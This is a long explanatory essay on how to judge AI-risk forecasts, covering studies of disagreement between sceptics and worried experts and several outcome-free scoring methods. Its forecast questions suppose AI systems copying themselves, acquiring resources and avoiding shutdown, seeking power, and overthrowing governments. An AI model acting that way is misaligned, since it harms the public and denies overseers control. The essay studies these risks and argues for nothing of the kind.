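This method doesn't work when the two views agree about the near future, as those of experts and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament often did. If both give an event a 40% chance, an observer who trusts them equally will still do so whatever happens, however many such events there are. In a follow-up study, people worried about AI gave an 88% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and sceptics gave 90%. Such an AI could therefore arrive without helping observers decide which group to believe about what it would do next. This doesn't make either view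 wrong, but observers would have to judge them on their arguments or wait for an event on which the views differ.

The near event must also be related to the distant one. According to *Improving judgments of existential risk*, forecasting tournaments can be used on such risks only if the short-run events are real precursors of the long-run ones.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives a real example. There had been reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, which might have shown up as a METR time horizon of eight hours by August. The horizon fell short of that, though it was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. Missing the eight-hour mark was evidence against the fastest scenarios. But by November 2026 METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so progress sped up further after the miss.

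### What the two camps expected to change their minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up study, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In this adversarial collaboration, eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and eleven experts who were worried about AI worked together for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. The worried group came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, so it doesn't represent experts in general.

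The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants, though many of those who changed their estimates gave reasons unrelated to the discussions. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the worried group 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

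Their main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would settle by 2030 and change their estimates as much as possible. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair, one from each camp, learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. If it was no, the worried group would be reassured that years of progress had passed without the danger appearing.

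Most of the best questions mattered to only one camp. Worried participants wanted to know how research on aligning AI with human intentions would go, while sceptics cared about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many of the usual measures of AI capability were weak cruxes for both camps. One of the most informative questions for each camp was whether its own members would change their minds. That is reasonable to watch, but it wouldn't show an outsider why they had changed their minds.

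The camps' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The worried camp put the chance that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being in the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. If the risk were the same every year, the sceptics' 30% would imply 2.7% by 2100. That is over twenty times their estimate for an existential catastrophe by that date, although part of the difference comes from the wider list of outcomes. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about when these events will happen, over periods too long for any question that resolves by 2030 to settle.

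### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues looked for better indicators by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters individually. They asked each person to estimate extinction risk, then to name events that would substantially change that estimate, and offered $1,000 for any question that ended up among the most valuable. The interviews produced "conditional trees", diagrams in which each branch shows how the risk changes if an event happens or doesn't. A team turned the events into 75 precise questions, which eight superforecasters answered, spending about a minute on each. Thirteen questions then went into a longer survey of the same superforecasters and eleven worried experts.

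They rated each question by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that its answer should remove. Let p be the current estimate, c the chance that the indicator happens, p₁ the estimate if it does and p₀ the estimate if it doesn't. Then

share removed = 1 − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)] / H(p)

where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). This is the skill score, under the log score, that a person expects their updated forecast to have against their current one. Take someone at 25% who sees a 20% chance of an indicator, and would go to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. The indicator removes about 5% of their uncertainty, even though it could cut their estimate by three quarters. The reader with even trust in two views would learn less than 1% about extinction from an event that moved them to 80/20.

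The most informative question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be shutting many people out of ordinary life. The answer would be "yes" if, for example, AI systems in a country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. Learning the answer would remove 3.55% of the superforecasters' uncertainty and 1.26% of the experts'. The superforecasters' figure depends on one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The differences between the questions were not statistically significant.

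The interview questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Learning the outcome of a famous bet on whether an AI would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, for example, would remove 0.27% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. For the experts, the most informative questions were later ones. Learning whether an AI that is both highly capable and aligned will exist by 2070 would remove 14.7% of their uncertainty, but the answer may be 44 years away, which may be too late to help.

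People's estimates can also change for reasons that no indicator captures. Seven of the superforecasters gave estimates again in early 2024 while working through combinations of events, and their average was 0.94%, up from about 0.25% the previous July. Two of them had quadrupled their estimates, perhaps because of the news and perhaps because thinking through scenarios made the risk seem more real. That change is much larger than most of the indicators could cause. Each "if it happens" figure is also a forecaster's prediction of their own future opinion, and nobody can check any of these until the first indicators settle in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) now lets anyone forecast the four best indicators together with the extinction question, which should give a larger sample than eight people.

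### Two claims from November 2026

Some recent predictions have much nearer dates. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The lead time is about thirteen months, so this is nearly a normal forecast, except that it isn't clear what would settle it. Legg uses the term roughly for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, but someone would have to specify which tasks, how reliably the AI must do them, and who decides. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, wants human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Very few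 people could pass that test, so an AI might meet Legg's definition years before it met Hassabis's.

If a panel agreed on a definition, Legg's 65% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.12 for a "yes" and 0.42 for a "no". If a doubter had said 25%, a "yes" would favour Legg by 2.6 to 1, and a "no" would favour the doubter by 2.1 to 1. A reader who had trusted both equally would put 72% on Legg after a "yes" and 32% after a "no". Either result would be useful, but neither would show that 65% was the right number. By the formula used for extinction, it would take about 155 independent questions to tell a forecaster who rightly says 65% from one who always says 50%.

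The other claim comes from a conversation between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Patel (2026) introduces the conversation, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, by saying that Erdil gives around 20%, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. In the conversation itself, Erdil gives 10–20% over the next three years to a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research so fast that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. The two versions describe the event differently and have different deadlines, the end of 2028 and November 2029. Assuming a constant rate, 10–20% over three years is only 7–14% by the end of 2028.

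If Erdil gives an explosion a 20% chance and Kokotajlo gives it 50%, an explosion would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil by 1.6 to 1. A reader who started out neutral would then put 71% on Kokotajlo after an explosion and 38% without one, even though this is one of the sharpest public disagreements about the next two years. An earlier test is whether AI research is fully automated in 2027, which Kokotajlo thinks slightly more likely than not and Erdil presumably doubts. Erdil's own predictions for 2027, which include AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large games store, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed, are less useful for comparing the two. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in the same year, so if these things happen, both of them will have been right.

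### Warnings that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect the outcome it predicts by changing what companies and governments do. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, adds the condition that nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the rest of the warning as a 50% chance of disaster if developers continue at full speed, and a call to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up.

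If developers heed a warning about AI risk and no catastrophe follows, scoring the warning as an ordinary forecast penalizes it even if it helped prevent the catastrophe. Forecasters can avoid this by giving a separate probability for each course of action. For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% without a pause in AI development and 10% with one, and the chance of a pause is 70%. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%, or 22%. Only the forecast for the course developers actually take can be scored.

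A forecaster whose predicted disaster never happens can always say that the warning prevented it. To rule this out, the forecaster has to state beforehand what would count as slowing down. Kokotajlo's prediction that humans will probably lose control also applies only if AI companies don't slow down substantially, and people could argue at length over whether a six-week delay at one company counts. The two conditional figures also don't measure how much a pause helps. Developers are most likely to pause when they have seen something alarming, so the worlds with a pause may have been more dangerous to begin with.

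The adversarial collaboration shows signs of this effect. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One of the conditional-tree questions was written with this in mind. It resolves yes only if AI unintentionally kills more than a million people by 2050 and experts then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk. Without the second condition, a yes could lower the estimated risk by 2100, because the disaster might have led to strict controls.

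Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. For instance, a claim that powerful AI is two years away could attract the investment that makes it possible.

### Opinions, and decisions that need them

A sceptic can fairly say that these numbers are opinions that look more precise than they are, since nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. Short-run accuracy in the persuasion tournament was unrelated to risk estimates, and some people's estimates quadrupled in a few months. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when the results are unlikely to embarrass them. They also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

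*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects to expressing AI risk as a single probability. Its example is a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and anyone who quoted one figure in that range would hide how little they know. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance dominates in AI risk, and recommends reporting the lower figure as "belief" and the upper one as "plausibility".

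That is a better description of what people know, but somebody still has to decide whether to pay for a precaution. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. If it costs 0.01% of what extinction would destroy, it is worth buying when the risk is above 0.1%, and both the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are above that. At ten times the cost, the threshold is 1%, so the experts would buy it and the superforecasters would not. A range from 0.38% to 3% therefore settles the decision at the lower cost but not at the higher one. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the choice, because not buying the measure amounts to treating the risk as below the threshold.

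Several of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration argued that different risk estimates can justify the same policies. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a plan for an intelligence explosion whether its probability is 20% or over 50%. Better forecasts are most useful for decisions about measures with drawbacks so large that only the higher estimate would justify them, such as a long pause in AI development.

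## Judging forecasts before the outcome is known

Decisions about AI risk have to be made before outcomes show which forecasts were good. Conditional trees identify events that will resolve sooner and should change people's estimates. Five other methods can test a forecast, or the person or system behind it, immediately. Each measures something that tends to go with accuracy, so a wrong forecast can still score well.

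### Backtests

In a backtest, researchers give a language model a question whose answer they already know and information from before some past date. The model gives a probability as if it were forecasting on that date, and the researchers can calculate a Brier score within hours instead of years.

The score is misleading if later information reaches the model. Questions that settled early can give away their own answers. For example, a question about whether Queen Elizabeth would reach her hundredth birthday could settle before that date only if she died. Search results can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese peace group Nihon Hidankyo, limited the results to January–September 2024, and found a page with a stated date of 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which it won in October. Websites often update a page without changing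 its date, or show current headlines beside an old article. Even a correctly dated page can leak information, because the search engine ranks old pages by what seems important today. A search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

A model's training can also leak outcomes, because it may include facts from after the stated cutoff. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its training cutoff and responded that it had no record of a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi that year. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. But companies publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's knowledge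 becomes unreliable, and later rounds of training can add newer facts. Paleka and colleagues consider a model's release date the safe limit for the information in its training, provided that the company doesn't add recent news to the model's standing instructions.

When researchers write questions afterwards from news reports, the questions can also reveal their answers, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers that had no information about the future answered over 80% of that dataset's yes/no questions correctly.

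Keeping later information out of a backtest takes a lot of work. In Murphy's test of AI forecasting systems, the search engine filtered pages by date, and an AI model discarded results that mentioned later events. The data tools returned only figures up to the forecast date, and the system blocked web pages that might show the answer. A different AI model then checked 2,272 search results. In its judgement, the first model had caught 320 of 341 leaks but had also discarded 577 harmless results. Only 1.5% of the results that got through contained later information, but they affected the searches for 14 of the 76 questions on which the system had searched the web. Nobody knows how much they changed the forecasts. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead measures leakage and adjusts the scores for it.

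Filtering can also make a model look better than it is. If an old article was wrong about what would happen and its publisher later corrected it, the filter removes it, and the model never receives the misleading version that a forecaster would have read at the time.

In a clean backtest, the lead time can't exceed the time since the model's cutoff, because the forecast date must fall after the cutoff and the outcome must already have happened. Murphy's main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a listed cutoff of January 2025, so in December 2026 it allows lead times of at most 23 months. A ten-year backtest would need a model trained on nothing written since 2016.

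Asking a current model to pretend it is in the past doesn't work well. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), up to 20% of responses from models prompted to write as people of the past included disclaimers, such as not being familiar with something "as of 1914". The paper concludes that only training a model from scratch on old text is guaranteed to avoid anachronism.

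Several such models exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds some for Polish text from before 1918 and lists ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, which have a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Their developers built them to keep later knowledge out of forecasting tests. TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, has the same purpose. Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

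Most tests of models trained on old text measure how well they represent the past. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found that such models assign increasingly low probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoff, while a modern model shows no such change. This is good evidence that the cutoffs work, but assigning a low probability to a piece of text is different from giving a useful probability that a war will start. In *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), models trained on historical text were the best at recognising answers that fitted the years 1831 to 1930, but couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write answers themselves. Murphy considers Talkie, a model with a 1930 cutoff, too poor at reasoning and using tools to forecast reliably.

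The models that researchers could test on 25-year forecasts are much weaker than the ones whose long-range forecasts people want to judge, and the shortage of old text makes this hard to fix. Even a very capable model trained only on text up to 1913 could be scored against only one history. The First World War affected nearly every outcome in that history, so the model's score could depend on a single forecast.

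### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, people predict other people's forecasts. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone answers the same questions, and prizes depend on how close the answers are to the other team's median. Scoring doesn't require knowing the outcome, so the method can be used for events in 2100 and for policies that no government will adopt.

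Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why rewarding a team for matching another team's answer might produce honest answers. If you expect the other team to research a question carefully, your best chance of matching its answer is to do the same. The argument depends on the other team's reputation. In one example, three people win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any research, and none of them would gain by changing their answer. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the research, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number, the other two have to do the research as well.

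The main experiment used questions that settled quickly, so the researchers could compare forecasts with real outcomes. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a random draw. In the table, errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better.

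| Group | Median error, central forecast | Median error, all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecast, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as rewarding accuracy directly. On all five percentiles combined, it worked slightly worse (p = 0.03). But the combined measure adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, so people would do best by giving the same central number five times. Because this penalizes an honest range, the difference is hard to interpret. The experiment also covers a lead time of less than four weeks.

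A second study applied the method to policy in the summer of 2020. Two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19. The teams' rankings for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supports some of the rankings, such as the low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

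The same forecasters were much too optimistic about the pandemic itself. In August 2020 their median forecast was 280,000 American deaths that year, and the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. Someone who had forecast 300,000 deaths for 2021 would probably have lost prize money for disagreeing with the other team. Two teams of similar people who read the same studies can agree closely because they have made the same mistake.

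If every forecaster's information is biased in the same direction, the forecasts gather around the biased value, and reciprocal scoring rates them very highly. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model excludes this case by assuming that each forecaster's information is correct on average.

The method can also encourage people to withhold what they know. A forecaster who has read an obscure but important article has an incentive to ignore it if the other team is unlikely to find it. Large teams reduce this problem, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they estimated the average difference at only 15%.

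On AI risk, the result would depend heavily on whose forecasts people have to predict. To win a contest at matching the superforecasters in the persuasion tournament, an expert should put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, even if they believe the experts' figure of 3%. The contest would show how well experts understand superforecasters, which is useful for finding out why the two groups disagree, but not which group is right.

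### Self-resolving prediction markets

An ordinary prediction market pays out when the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that uses its own final forecast in place of the outcome. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast there is a small chance that the market ends. If the final forecast is r, someone who moved the market's probability from q₀ to q earns

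r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Someone who raises the probability from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the market ends at 80% and loses 0.17 if it ends at 40%. The last few people receive a flat fee instead. Forecasters don't know whether they will be among the last few, so they all have a reason to take the task seriously. An organiser who wants about 20 scored forecasts and ten flat fees would give the market a 1 in 30 chance of ending after each forecast. Each participant would then have about a 71% chance of being scored.

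Asking people to predict the final forecast leads them to report what they believe, provided that the last forecaster has all the earlier information and more. If I think an event is 70% likely, I should also expect a better-informed person's probability to be 70% on average. If I expected it to be higher, I would already have reason to raise my own.

Participants could still gain by exaggerating, because their forecasts may mislead the last person, who sees them, and because agreement earns a higher score when both forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears when enough independent information arrives between a forecast and the end of the market, which is why the last few people aren't scored.

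The proof needs five assumptions:

- Participants are perfectly rational, don't mind financial risk and know this about one another.
- They start from the same beliefs before seeing their own evidence.
- Different evidence always leads to different probabilities, so others can work out what someone has seen.
- Once the true answer is fixed, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
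- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is overwhelming.

The assumptions of shared starting beliefs and independent evidence are doubtful for AI risk. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start from the same beliefs can't keep disagreeing once they know each other's conclusions. But in the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' and worried participants' forecasts were still 0.12% and 20% after eight weeks. If both camps joined a self-resolving market, payments would depend partly on which camp the last person came from. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts, which would reduce the role of luck without settling the disagreement. Participants in both camps also read many of the same papers, so their evidence is far from independent.

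Everyone could also decide to repeat the same number, but they would then earn nothing, which is less than they could expect from honest forecasting.

Srinivasan and colleagues provide a theory but no experiment, and call empirical tests the most important next step. Tests of related schemes have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, which turned out to predict about 75% of the outcomes correctly. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the outcomes, as in an ordinary market, so their success is no evidence that self-resolving markets work. According to the survey, there is little reason to expect them to, since a price that depends only on later prices resembles a financial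 bubble.

If the design did work, it would solve one problem with market prices for distant events. Traders would receive their money within weeks, so they would no longer lose years of interest by correcting the price of a contract about 2040.

### Consistency checks

Some forecasts are certain to be wrong. If a forecaster gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell the forecaster a one-dollar contract on each for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most one dollar. This check doesn't require knowing who wins, so it also works on questions about 2100.

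Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote groups of related questions and measured how much guaranteed profit a trader could make from each model's answers. They tested eight language models from 2024, some with different prompts, against ten rules of probability. They compared inconsistency with accuracy on questions that had settled by August 2024. The table shows some of the correlations with the Brier score, where a positive number means that less consistent models tended to be less accurate.

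| Check | Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Same question, same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

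The check on conditional probabilities was the best guide to accuracy, and several of the simpler checks were of little use. All the correlations come from a small group of models, so they are uncertain. With a dozen forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. A general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score on the same two sets of questions.

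Even OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, was often inconsistent. On over half of the negation pairs, its error was at least as serious as giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 110%. It did about as badly when the researchers only reworded a question.

Making a model's forecasts more consistent didn't reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked a model several related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together better. The adjusted answers did better on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules or on the Brier score. A forecaster can satisfy several rules without knowing anything. Someone who always says 50% passes the negation and rewording checks but fails the conditional check, because 50% for A and 50% for B if A happens requires 25% for both happening.

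Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks based on 900 questions about events up to 2028, so that researchers can compare models before any of the events happen. The same approach can find mistakes in forecasts about AI. Someone who gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 if it arrives by then, must give a catastrophe by 2100 at least a 10% chance. If they say 3%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. Forecasters also contradict themselves if they give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2035. But a sceptic who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.12% and a worried expert who puts it at 20% can both pass every check.

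### The updating test

Forecasters can also make mistakes in how they revise their forecasts. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance and doesn't revise the forecast before the outcome is known. The probability then moves to 0% if the event doesn't happen, a squared change of 0.01, or to 100% if it does, a squared change of 0.81. The average squared change is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals the uncertainty at the start, 0.1 × 0.9.

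Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that this holds however often a rational forecaster updates. For forecasts p₀, p₁, …, p_T,

expected sum of (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² = expected value of p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)

The left side is the total movement and the right side is the fall in uncertainty. For a single update from p to p′, the difference between the two is (2p − 1)(p − p′). A rational forecaster can't expect their probability to rise or fall on average, so the expected value of p − p′ is zero, and so is the expected difference. The test needs only a record of probabilities, not the news the forecaster saw or how the question resolved.

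A forecaster who starts at 10% and swings ten times between 10% and 20% accumulates a total movement of 0.10, or 0.01 per swing. That already exceeds the 0.09 expected from the first forecast through settlement, and settlement will add more. This suggests overreaction to news, but rational forecasters sometimes move a lot too. Under Augenblick and Rabin's bound, we can reject rational updating at the 5% level for a single record that starts at 10% only if its movement exceeds 1.64, or 164 such swings.

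That bound is deliberately cautious, and a different calculation makes these swings look more suspicious. A rational forecaster at 10% reaches 20% at most half the time, since otherwise the average forecast would rise above 10%. By the same reasoning, a forecaster at 20% returns to 10% at most eight times in nine. The chance of five such round trips is therefore at most (1/2 × 8/9)⁵, or 1.7%. But this figure is valid only if the analyst chose the two levels beforehand, because an analyst who looks through hundreds of records for strange patterns will find some by luck. Rounding can also create swings, because someone who rounds to the nearest ten points and whose real estimate hovers around 15% would produce the same record.

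The test has more power with many forecasters. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events in the IARPA tournament. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair passed the test after the researchers removed very brief price changes. An algorithm's forecasts of baseball games moved slightly too little.

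Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone who follows AI news daily could therefore make too much of each product announcement and too little of a real change in the pace of progress.

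Researchers have also applied such tests to language models. A model's starting probability shouldn't predict the direction of its next change. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether it does, using questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and other sources. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that every model it tested overreacted to new data. It also corrected a flaw in both tests. If random error makes a starting probability too high, the next one will probably be lower, which looks like overreaction even when there is none.

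Most AI forecasts are hard to test in this way. Many are dates, and the rule doesn't apply to a median date, or to an expected date unless the forecaster also reports how uncertain it is. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance that human-level AI will take 10,000 years. If they lower that chance to 0.9%, their expected date becomes about ten years earlier, though their view has hardly changed. So swings between 2030 and 2040 don't prove that a forecaster is reasoning poorly.

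A probability for a fixed deadline, such as human-level AI by the end of 2030, can be tested, but slowly. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their statistical test only for data with a total movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) of at least 3. Someone who changes their estimate by five percentage points every quarter produces 0.01 of movement a year, so the test would need 300 years of such forecasts. A hundred forecasters could provide them in three years, but their forecasts would not be independent because they would all be reacting to the same news.

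The result can also be misleading when forecasts keep moving the same way, as many forecasts of AI progress have since 2022. If someone goes from 10% to 50% in ten equal steps, the total movement is 0.016, while uncertainty rises by 0.16. The test indicates too much movement, although a steady climb suggests that the person is reacting too slowly. If they then go from 50% to 90% in ten more equal steps, the test indicates too little movement. A simpler check is whether someone's revisions usually go in the same direction, because a forecaster who can predict their next revision should make it now.

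A large relative change in a small probability is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Seven superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk rose from about 0.25% to 0.94%, but a rational forecaster who started at 0.25% could reach 0.94% up to 27% of the time, since 0.25 / 0.94 is about 0.27.

### What each method can show

| Method | What it can detect | What it can't show about distant dates |
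|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Lack of skill on past events | Skill at lead times longer than the age of the model's cutoff |
| Reciprocal scoring | Careless forecasts, and misunderstanding of other forecasters | Whether the other team is right |
| Self-resolving market | Forecasts that better-informed people later reverse | Whether the final forecast is right |
| Consistency checks | Sets of probabilities that can't all be right | Which consistent set is closest to the truth |
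| Updating test | Habitual overreaction or underreaction | Whether the forecaster started from a sensible probability |

Only backtests compare forecasts with real events. The other methods don't use outcomes, so they work at any lead time but can't detect an error that everybody shares. They are better at ruling out bad forecasts than at choosing between good ones. For example, a forecaster who breaks the rules of probability, or whose estimates jump after every headline, deserves less trust, even on questions about 2100.

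### Finding skilled forecasters sooner

Scores that don't need outcomes may be most useful for identifying good forecasters early. Suppose two people forecast events that each have a true chance of 50%. One is usually five points away from the true chance, and the other is 15 points away. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.15² − 0.05², or 0.02, while luck shifts the difference on a single question by about 0.16. The expected difference reaches the usual threshold for significance only after about 240 settled questions.

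Now suppose organisers score each person by the squared distance from the crowd's current forecast while the questions are still open. If the crowd is usually ten points away from the true chance, and its errors are unrelated to either person's, luck shifts the difference between their scores by only about 0.03, so ten questions are enough to tell who is better. The crowd is less accurate than the better forecaster, but it is a much less noisy standard than a single yes-or-no outcome.

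The advantage disappears if the crowd and the weaker forecaster make the same mistakes. If the true chance is 50%, the crowd says 40%, and the two people say 55% and 35%, the weaker forecaster gets the better score. This could easily have happened with AI since 2022, because most forecasters underestimated progress. Anyone who correctly expected faster progress would have looked like a poor forecaster until the benchmark results came in. Organisers can reduce this problem by using crowd-based scores only while questions are open and replacing them with Brier scores once they settle.

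Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock propose a broader version in *Improving judgments of existential risk*. They would keep ordinary accuracy scores and also test how well people predict other forecasters' judgements about long-range scenarios. The tests would also cover which questions are most informative, which explanations are most insightful and which measures would reduce risk most. They argue that even modest gains in knowledge, limited to the next one to five years, would save many lives in expectation.
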